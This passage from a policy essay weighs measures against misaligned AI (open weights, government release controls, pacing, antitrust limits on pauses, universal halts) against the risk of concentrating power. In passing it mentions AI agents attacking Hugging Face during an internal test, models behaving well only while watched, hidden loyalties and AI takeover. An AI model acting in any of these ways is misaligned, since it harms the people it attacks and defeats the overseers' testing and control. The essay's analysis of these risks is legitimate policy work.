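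Both sides see some value in delay. Hendrycks and colleagues describe nonproliferation as a way of buying time for governments to make society more resilient, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that holding back a model may help in the short run. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar models became widely available. A few months can therefore be valuable if defenders are ready to use them. The two sides disagree more seriously about what to do when the delay ends, and whether governments will build defences while they believe the restrictions are working.

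The 2026 essay is about misuse, where resilience is easier to picture. Better software repairs and disease surveillance would also hinder a misaligned AI, but no one has shown that ordinary defences would stop an AI much more capable than the people maintaining them.

### Who gains power when weights are public?

Publishing a model's weights shares only one source of power. People also need chips to do much with the model, and to keep up, they need a way to get the next one.

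Open weights give businesses some independence from developers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what two American companies told the House committees. Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company pays the Chinese developers or has a contract with them. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, could not switch off Airbnb's assistant, whereas customers around the world lost access to Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it in June.

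Individuals gain less from the largest models. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model requires at least 13 chips. At $5.60 an hour for each chip, the price assumed earlier for a training run, running them all year costs about $640,000. A large company could easily afford this, and so could some universities. Most people would have to use a hosting company, which can spread the cost over many customers but can also refuse service. They would still be better off than with a closed model, because several hosts can offer the same weights and compete on price.

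Open weights are popular partly because of smaller models, which are much easier to run. Özcan and colleagues report that among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others. Download figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people can use a model close to the frontier.

The number of chips matters even more if AI systems come to do most of the work in the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on the quality of its AI and the number of chips available to run it. If a company with 100,000 chips and a university with 100 have the same model, the company can run a thousand times as many copies. This supports Amodei's claim that open weights mostly shift power towards whoever has the most chips. But the university is much better off than it would be with an inferior model. It could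 look for the same security holes as the company, and would better understand what the company's AI could do.

Improving a model is harder still. Fine-tuning is cheap, which explains the hundreds of thousands of variants, but it seldom produces a new frontier model, which costs billions to train, as Konwinski says. AI Frontiers, which argues strongly for openness, concedes that only a few rich companies may be able to build such models, and that those willing to give them away may do so only for a while. Meta used to promote open models as a way to control its own destiny. By August 2025 it had delayed its largest one and suggested it might keep future models closed.

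The House chairmen report similar signs in China. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Users can keep a model they have downloaded, but its developer decides whether to release a new one. If progress is fast, the old model loses much of its value within months. Open weights therefore protect users much better against a company that raises its prices than against one that pulls far ahead and stops releasing its models.

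#### Outside safety research

Open weights also let outsiders study misalignment, so restricting them could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which an ordinary customer of a closed model can't do, and retrain it to see how its behaviour changes. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies have frontier models, only their employees can do this research. People who can download a model can also test it without its developer's cooperation. In September, for example, a government centre and a competitor both published assessments of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities.

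Even with open weights, researchers can't answer some of the most important questions. Developers often publish weights without the training data or the full code, as Özcan and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't always tell where a behaviour came from. The House chairmen warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, which could include a secret loyalty. The most capable models are usually closed, so researchers who rely on open ones are studying systems that are some months old, and could miss any dangerous kinds of misalignment that appear only in the most capable models. Developers could instead let outsiders work with a closed model, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the July attack, though the developer then chooses whom to admit.

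#### Competition between companies and countries

The evidence that open weights increase competition is fairly strong. The House chairmen, who want American companies to stop relying on Chinese models, found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Open weights put pressure on closed developers to lower their prices. They also help companies that don't train models, which can build products without depending on a supplier that might become a rival.

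The effect between countries is harder to judge. The US commission that advises Congress on China concluded that sharing models helps Chinese developers innovate near the frontier despite having fewer chips, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Sharing models therefore makes it less likely that one country's companies will get far ahead of everyone else, but it also makes racing more likely, because the leaders can't count on having time to slow down.

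Cheap models could concentrate power later. The House Homeland Security Committee report says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing, and it describes their open releases as a deliberate strategy to create dependence. If low prices drove other open developers out of business, a few companies with ties to the Chinese government could have much more influence over what everybody uses. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model in a larger system, which suggests that switching is slow but that dependence is hardly permanent.

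### The dispute of 2026

The argument became urgent in July, when a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers it suspected of improper distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so some capability can spread even when the original model's weights stay secret.

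The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July, argues that open weights widen access, encourage competition and give customers control over their own data. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from banning or limiting open models, and is surprised that it defends distillation as a normal technique.

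Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Microsoft and Amazon rent them out. DoorDash saves money by using Chinese models and was already under investigation by the House committees. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, are less obvious supporters, and neither signed at first. But the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish anything, so they gave up little by signing. These commercial motives are a reason to give the number of signatures less weight than the evidence, though they don't make the arguments wrong. The letter offers very little evidence for its claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety.

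Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei responded on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He admitted that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but thought it would do little for safety because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

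This last point is hard to dispute, and it also applies to misalignment. If a ban stopped American companies from using a misaligned Chinese model, everybody else could still download it. The ban would reduce competition in the United States and leave most of the risk in place.

Amodei wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in each. Chip controls hold back its Chinese rivals, and limits on distillation would stop competitors from copying its models cheaply. Anthropic already does a lot of testing and could probably bear the expense of compulsory tests more easily than a new company. His proposal would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which reduces this advantage but does not eliminate it.

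His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI first. This has little to do with open weights, since that government might well keep its model secret. Misuse and misalignment are his secondary concerns. Anyone who shares this ranking has good reason to care more about chips than about whether model weights are published.

Konwinski had already criticised Anthropic on other grounds in his essay on concentrated power. He fears what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where a scientist can work on the best models only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He compares AI with the early internet, when telecommunications and computing companies had strong reasons to build closed networks. Researchers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee made technical choices that let anyone connect or build a website without asking permission. Databricks, which Konwinski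 co-founded, signed the July letter. It helps customers build their own AI systems, so it would benefit from a more open industry.

He does not support openness in all circumstances, and his comparison with the 1990s web helps explain why. Someone could put up a website then with an ordinary computer, but joining the AI frontier takes far more computing power. Published weights would therefore not be enough without the shared computing he wants for researchers.

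The November report came from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They compare Chinese models with the cheap telecommunications equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American networks. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and an American programme to develop open-weight models (Smalley 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

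Garbarino and Moolenaar have political reasons to be tough on China, and they consulted American frontier developers, which compete with the models in question. Some of their main evidence about GLM-5.3 comes from an American developer whose findings match those Anthropic published. But they are not trying to protect closed models from open ones in general. Their American programme would give businesses more choice and would be a better answer to concentrated power than a ban. Keeping models whose behaviour is uncertain out of power stations is also a reasonable precaution against misalignment, wherever the models come from.

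*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a republished Reuters story, reports that officials have discussed a milder measure: making companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. This would shame some companies into switching, though it was unclear in mid-November whether the idea had much support. If the rule covered all models, it could also help people find copies of a model that turned out to be misaligned.

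### Delay, testing and partial release

A developer can delay releasing a model's weights. OpenAI released the open model GPT-OSS in August 2025, two days before the more capable GPT-5, partly because the model was behind the frontier. A year later, Zhipu postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, said this was the first case they knew of in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu said it had added several layers of protection, but Anthropic's researchers got past them easily, which suggests that a delay is of little use unless the developer uses the time effectively.

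Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders a head start against misuse. It also gives people time to notice strange behaviour that could indicate misalignment while the developer can still withdraw the model. In the meantime, only the developer and its chosen customers have the model. AI Frontiers warns that a permanent gap between closed and open models would produce "digital feudalism", with everyone else renting essential tools from a few companies.

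The length of a delay is a poor measure of how much power it concentrates. If AI progress doubles in speed, a six-month delay holds back what used to be a year's worth of improvement. A rule that seems moderate now could therefore become severe during an intelligence explosion. It would be safer to give a specific reason for each delay, such as repairing a set of software flaws, and to publish the weights when that work is done.

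Testing before release has the widest support. Amodei wants it, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. AI Frontiers would accept outside evaluations if necessary, as long as developers could still publish unless there was strong evidence of danger. Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already advises developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release.

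Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so a fair test of one, unlike a test of a closed model, should remove them too and measure what the model can do without them. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a filter and try again, but an open developer would have to take the dangerous ability out of the model itself, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data. Open developers will therefore fail more often under a rule that sounds neutral. This disadvantage exists because published weights can't be recalled, so it isn't necessarily a sign of regulatory capture, but the choice of threshold will still affect which developers survive in the market.

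One way to set the threshold is by marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with other models. If an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another does little to stop terrorists but reduces competition. This reasoning doesn't work for misalignment, because a separately trained model may have acquired different goals, so each one is a new risk even if it has no new capabilities.

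Tests for misalignment are also less reliable, because a model may behave well while people are watching. If a misaligned model passes, the developer may be able to correct the mistake while the weights are closed, but can't undo it once they are public. That justifies a stricter standard for publishing frontier models than for selling access to them, at least until the tests improve. Developers could first share the weights with a larger group of independent researchers, so that more people examine the model before it is published. It would be better if the developer did not choose those researchers alone.

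All of this depends heavily on whether China takes part. Amodei says that testing would need to be global to be effective, and he thinks the Chinese government might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument, citing the American programme that helped secure Soviet weapons materials after 1991. If Chinese developers stayed outside the system, compulsory tests would delay American open models while leaving businesses free to download Chinese ones, which is close to the situation Garbarino and Moolenaar are trying to end.

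## Licensing releases and slowing the frontier

Compulsory tests are of little use unless somebody can stop a model that fails them, and whoever can do that has power over its developer. Three kinds of measure would create this power:

- Release licensing lets a developer train a model and use it internally, but the developer needs permission to sell or publish it.
- Pacing makes the companies with the most capable models slow down while the companies behind them carry on.
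- A universal halt stops everyone, including governments, from training models beyond a set limit.

Release licensing does the least about misalignment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, which a release licence would not have covered. A developer that fails to get a licence also keeps its model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer think it is safe to release their companies' most powerful models. If a regulator agreed with them, the public would go without those models while the companies kept using them for research, and the gap between the companies and everyone else would widen.

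### The release controls of 2026

In 2026 the US government gained something close to a power to license releases without Congress passing a law to create one. This began in June with Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. Anton Leicht writes in *Locked Down*, an essay on state control of AI, that the order sets up a "voluntary" arrangement in which the government sees frontier models before anyone else and has about four weeks to consider each one. The National Security Agency decides which models are a matter of national security.

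Amodei wanted the order to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his proposal for compulsory testing, which would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He has also written that the measures Anthropic had mostly supported until then, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, are not enough.

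On 12 June, two days after Axios published its story, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. Leicht thinks the administration overreacted because it felt left out of the decision to release them. Before officials accepted Fable 5, Anthropic had to demonstrate its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so the model can refuse them, over several rounds of negotiation.

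Officials also stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing. They asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI limited their first release. The administration was supposed to publish a framework explaining how it would control access to frontier models, but refused.

Worries about cyberattacks drove these steps. Leicht says the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, became involved because small banks feared being hacked. A classifier that blocks a hacker's request does not stop a model from pursuing its own goals during a test, so the events of June show more about power than about misalignment.

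The executive branch gained the most. It took one company's best product off the market and later let it return, and it delayed a competitor's product, without publishing the standard it applied. Anthropic and OpenAI lost some independence, but they had staff who could negotiate with officials for weeks. A start-up with a single product might not survive a 19-day interruption, and it can't design a model to meet secret criteria. Outside evaluators gained little, because they had no published standard to test models against.

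The large developers did not necessarily lose power over everyone else, because a government can gain power over a few companies while those companies gain power over the people who depend on them. On 30 June, as Anthropic prepared to bring Fable 5 back, AI researchers, chief executives and academics met in San Francisco. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes overwhelming concern among them about the concentration of power at the frontier developers.

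### How small security steps could add up to state control

Leicht does not think anybody is plotting to take over the industry. He describes anxious officials and developers dealing with one danger at a time, in roughly this order:

1. Officials tell developers that they want a say in decisions that affect security. They have no legal authority to insist, but developers agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them.
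2. Officials discourage open models by tightening procurement rules and putting quiet pressure on the companies that host them.
3. Because an intelligence agency sees every frontier model first, it can delay the ones that worry it simply by taking longer over its tests.
4. A president who wants to go further uses existing laws, such as the export rules and the Defense Production Act, to turn a private company into something close to a government body.

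Each new restriction tends to start out harsh. Officials soften it after protests but keep part of it. Eventually cloud companies need permission to host a model, developers need it to release one, and multinationals need it to export the weights, and nobody can predict whether officials will grant it.

Leicht thinks state control could last much longer for AI than it did for earlier technologies. Governments failed to suppress encryption because software was hard to contain, but AI depends on chips, large data centres and investors who need the government's goodwill. A government that controlled the best AI could also use it to watch for other people's projects and stay ahead of them.

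So far, events fit this account. Officials lifted the controls on Fable 5, but Leicht expects that no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without consulting them first. But the record covers only a few months, and a theory that governments withdraw part of each restriction is compatible with almost any outcome except complete withdrawal. David Sacks, for example, campaigned against an earlier version of the June order and won a short delay and a shorter review period. Leicht treats this as a defeat, but a less pessimistic observer could say that resistance worked. There would be stronger evidence either way if Congress or a court took back some of the authority, or if several years passed without either trying.

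His argument should also worry people who care only about misalignment. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, and their findings are public. If an intelligence agency had been in charge, outside experts might never have learned what the AI agents did. Leicht thinks people worried about safety and people who want faster progress could become allies, since both have reason to distrust secret control by the security services.

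#### Leicht's remedies

Leicht considers the case for security measures too strong to oppose directly, so he looks for ways to spread the resulting power. He wants civilian agencies within the executive branch to keep a role. Once officials classify the important information, only intelligence agencies can see it, and they can argue that nobody else is qualified to make the decisions.

He also wants Congress to pass a basic law soon, even if a later one would be better written. His preferred bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. Waiting is risky because laws that Congress passes in an emergency often give the executive more power. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which followed the September 2001 attacks.

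Leicht would place some of the authority outside the government. If independent evaluators became better at testing models than the National Security Agency, it would be harder to justify giving the agency the job. He also favours the example of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but can't regulate airlines. He would give whistleblowers more protection, including those on defence projects. He urges supporters of open models to look for ways to remove dangerous abilities so that users can't put them back.

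These remedies would mostly limit the executive and do less to limit the companies' power. They also assume that most officials would be glad to share the burden, and Leicht admits that the remedies would not stop a government determined to get around them.

Congress has not acted yet. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto it (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Until a law passes, the government controls releases mainly through informal pressure and old statutes, which Leicht considers the methods most open to abuse.

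### The pacing proposals

Supporters of pacing are much more directly concerned with misalignment. The employees' statement calling for tools to slow AI development had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Sam Altman said he had discussed the need for a slowdown.

In September, senior people at the companies went further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps:

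- Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying the alignment of those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

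Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen observe that two months later there were no new laws or real enforcement.

#### The five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November is more specific about what the law should require. It sets out five principles:

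- Risk assessments: a company would assess the dangers of each new frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally. It would publicly disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, among others. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
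- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have to admit outside evaluators and give them roughly employee-like access.
- A speed limit: when a company had trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
- Pacing: an agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

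Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without imminent danger. This would fill the gap in release licensing by covering models that a company uses only internally. It would also be a much greater power, because an official who can block training decides which companies stay at the frontier, while blocking a release costs a company some sales.

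Amodei recognises the danger and wants decisions to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a phrase that fairly describes how officials handled the releases in June. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing AI risks is too immature. He sees huge problems with letting a government block models but still prefers it to trusting the companies. If he is right about the science, the evaluators would gain power too, because when nobody can prove whether a model is safe, an agency's decision depends heavily on whose opinion the law requires it to consult.

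In September, Amodei also considered a limit on the compute that companies may use for research into more capable AI. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. The AI Futures Project favours the limit on research compute. For anyone worried about concentrated power, the limit has the advantages that officials could enforce it with less discretion and that a company using little compute would not have to prove anything. But it would slow a careful company as much as a careless one of the same size.

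#### How much time a waiting period buys

Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. In the model, the waiting period delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The range of possible results was wide.

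Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Lifland estimates that continuing it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, but continued its other research. Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low.

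*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic might lose its place in the race by waiting a few weeks, without giving the world much more time, since its rivals and its own researchers keep working. This is a stronger argument for rules that bind all the leading companies than for voluntary delays by one of them.

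OpenAI's proposal on the same day covers enforcement in less detail. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI can surpass people, and developers could raise those limits as they proved their safeguards. They warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond human understanding. But Parekh points out that they give no role to government, set no waiting period and don't explain who would enforce the limits. This avoids creating a powerful new agency, but it leaves the companies to judge themselves.

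### Would slowing the leaders protect them?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that tests, audits and assessments are mostly fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb. Businesses that adapt many small models for their own purposes, he said, could not afford to put each one through the same process. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a related criticism that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up.

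Amodei had partly answered this in his August reply to Gavin Baker, saying that pacing should hold back only the best models and let other developers catch up. Whether pacing would do that depends on how the law defines a more capable model.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each need four months to produce a new generation of models, and one is two generations ahead. A 60-day wait that applied only to the leader would lengthen its cycle to six months. After a year, the leader would have produced two more generations and its rival three, halving the gap. After two years, they would be level. If the wait applied to both companies, the leader would still be two generations ahead after two years, and its rival would need 12 months instead of eight to reach the leader's starting position.

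The first version applies if the law compares a new model with the best one in the industry, and the second if it compares the model with the same company's previous one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is for models that advance the frontier, which suggests the first version. The speed limit in the November essay is for frontier models "with significantly greater capabilities", without specifying which models they are compared with, so legislators could write it either way.

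Even under the first version, the leader could sell its model to customers during the wait, because the speed limit covers only the model's use in AI research. Capability thresholds are also harder on followers than a waiting period is. A smaller company could catch up freely until it reached a threshold, but would then have to produce the same evidence of safety as the leader, with less money and no experience of the process. At that point, pacing would work much like licensing, and Sacks's argument about fixed costs would apply.

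Sacks's point about small custom models is weaker, because the November principles cover frontier models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If Congress extended the rules to such models because of misuse, it would burden the businesses that Sacks describes.

Karpf objects on different grounds. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that everything in the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to require other companies to do what Anthropic already does. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and an evaluator on a much lower salary would eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that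 failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. He says bank supervisors are different because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

Amodei addresses some of this in the November essay. He now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. Under such a law, the difference in pay and Anthropic's commercial interest would remain. Karpf had complained that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut, which took place less than two weeks before the essay appeared.

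Two other parts of the November plan count against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that companies should still be liable for harm they cause even if they followed the rules. A company seeking protection would more naturally ask for one weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. State laws and lawsuits also give people ways to challenge the company if the federal agency becomes too friendly with it. But complying with 50 sets of rules would be harder for small companies than for large ones.

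The charge of regulatory capture is most persuasive when applied to compulsory tests and a licence to train, and least persuasive when applied to a waiting period that binds only the leading company. Such a waiting period would delay the leader without burdening its followers.

Pacing that lets others catch up doesn't protect the leader, but it may be bad for safety, because having more developers at the frontier raises the chance that one of them is reckless. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites Anthropic's own warning that a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could make everyone less safe. Capability thresholds are a partial remedy, because a follower would have to meet the leader's safety standard before going any further. But they also require stronger authority than any other kind of pacing, so using them to reduce the risk from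 misaligned AI could increase the risk of concentrated power.

### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

The companies could avoid the need for a powerful agency if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Felstead, who studies competition law at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains why American law might forbid such an agreement.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic example, and a coordinated pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

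The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer should stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should then stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. Felstead considers three versions:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because the companies have not agreed to anything.
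- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.
- The companies sign a formal agreement with one another. This is the most likely to be illegal *per se*.

The features that would make a pause work also make it look like an illegal agreement. Companies will trust a pause only if every company commits to it, lets others check its compliance and faces a penalty for breaking it. In court, each of these features would help to prove that the companies had conspired to restrict output.

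Saying that their purpose was safety might not protect the companies. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. A court might be more sympathetic to companies trying to prevent a catastrophe. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and its general counsel may not want to risk years of litigation.

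Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on when they would accept a safety agreement. A statute would be the simplest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement to stop are not conspiring. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. The September accord was voluntary, so it does not provide the legal requirement Felstead has in mind.

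The antitrust problem matters to people worried about concentrated power because competition law is one of the main protections against a few companies controlling an industry. If the government exempted frontier developers from it, they could meet to decide how fast AI should progress and might also settle other matters, such as prices. Felstead therefore opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. A statute would give this power to the state instead of the companies, and under either approach someone has to enforce the pause for it to hold.

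### Universal halts and who would enforce them

Pacing may not provide enough time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short for the United States to do this alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei still opposes a halt, partly because he believes safe development is possible.

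Appeals have not persuaded companies to pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but, as Felstead recalls, no company paused. More recent plans rely on law and inspection.

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who leads the institute, made one such proposal in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to ban systems that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and independence, while allowing AI tools without this combination. His plan includes a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations on training, a limit on how fast anyone can run a model, strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems and security features built into chips.

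The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement later that year. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Members would track AI chips, monitor all but the smallest clusters and ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI applications.

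The two caps would affect competition differently. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run at Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would cost about $5 billion, and one at the lower cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would cost about $5 million. Aguirre's cap would leave room for smaller companies to catch up. The lower cap is about one-twentieth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so nobody could legally train a rival to the leading companies' existing models from scratch. If those companies could keep selling their larger models, a treaty intended to stop the race could give them a protected market. Governments could reduce this problem by regulating the companies' prices or making them license their models, and businesses could still use open models already published.

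However, a halt would prevent the most dangerous kind of lead, in which a company uses an intelligence explosion to outgrow its competitors and its government. People would also keep the jobs that give them some power to refuse orders, unless existing AI could replace them. A halt that everybody obeyed might do more than any other measure against misalignment to limit what future holders of power could do with AI.

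Enforcing it would require very broad authority. The lower the cap, the more people inspectors have to watch. The draft agreement would require monitoring of clusters larger than about 16 H100 chips, which a university department could own. At 30 per cent of full speed, 16 of them would take more than six years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the limit leaves a wide safety margin but means inspecting many harmless computers. A ban on research would require even broader authority, because somebody has to decide what scientists can study and publish.

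In the institute's plan, most of this authority would belong to the United States and China. Because they are rivals, each would have strong reasons to look for cheating by the other, which is a check that a single national project would not have. Smaller countries would have much less protection, because if the two superpowers agreed with each other, they could use control over chips to pressure everyone else.

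A halt could also concentrate power quickly if governments exempted themselves from it. Officials could argue that they needed stronger models to detect violations. With that exemption, the enforcement body would become the single project that the halt was meant to avoid, and it would have no legal competitors. A safer agreement would let inspectors into military and intelligence facilities as well as commercial data centres. Governments have accepted some intrusive inspections of nuclear sites, but persuading them to let a rival examine the computers their spies use would be harder.

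Even a well-enforced halt needs rules for ending it. According to Felstead, Anthropic accepts that a credible pause has to specify what would trigger it, what would lift it and who would decide. If one body could declare superintelligence safe to build, companies and governments would try to influence the decision. Requiring both the United States and China to agree would make it harder for either to break away, but would also let each block the other's progress indefinitely.

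## Measures that leave many developers in place

Single projects, licences and halts change who holds power because they either remove developers or give somebody authority over them. Alignment research need not do either. A researcher who finds a better way to train models can publish it, and every developer can use it without asking permission. If even such research makes concentrated power more likely, the conflict between reducing that risk and reducing the risk of misaligned AI extends well beyond regulation.

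### Alignment research and the people it serves

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe a dilemma. A misaligned AGI may take over for its own purposes, but the people who control an aligned AGI could use it to take over. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing other goals, so the plan seems to depend on alignment.

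Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the conflict is avoidable in principle, because it depends on whose goals the AI shares. An AI aligned with a group may disregard everyone outside it, which is almost all of humanity if the group is a company's board. The group could instead include everyone whose interests matter morally, so alignment does not by definition lead to abuse. But nobody has shown how to align an AI with everyone, and companies and governments have strong incentives to favour themselves.

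Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might share enough of people's goals to leave them in control without carrying out every instruction its owner gives. But partial alignment could instead let someone use the AI to cause a catastrophe while doing little to prevent the AI from taking over.

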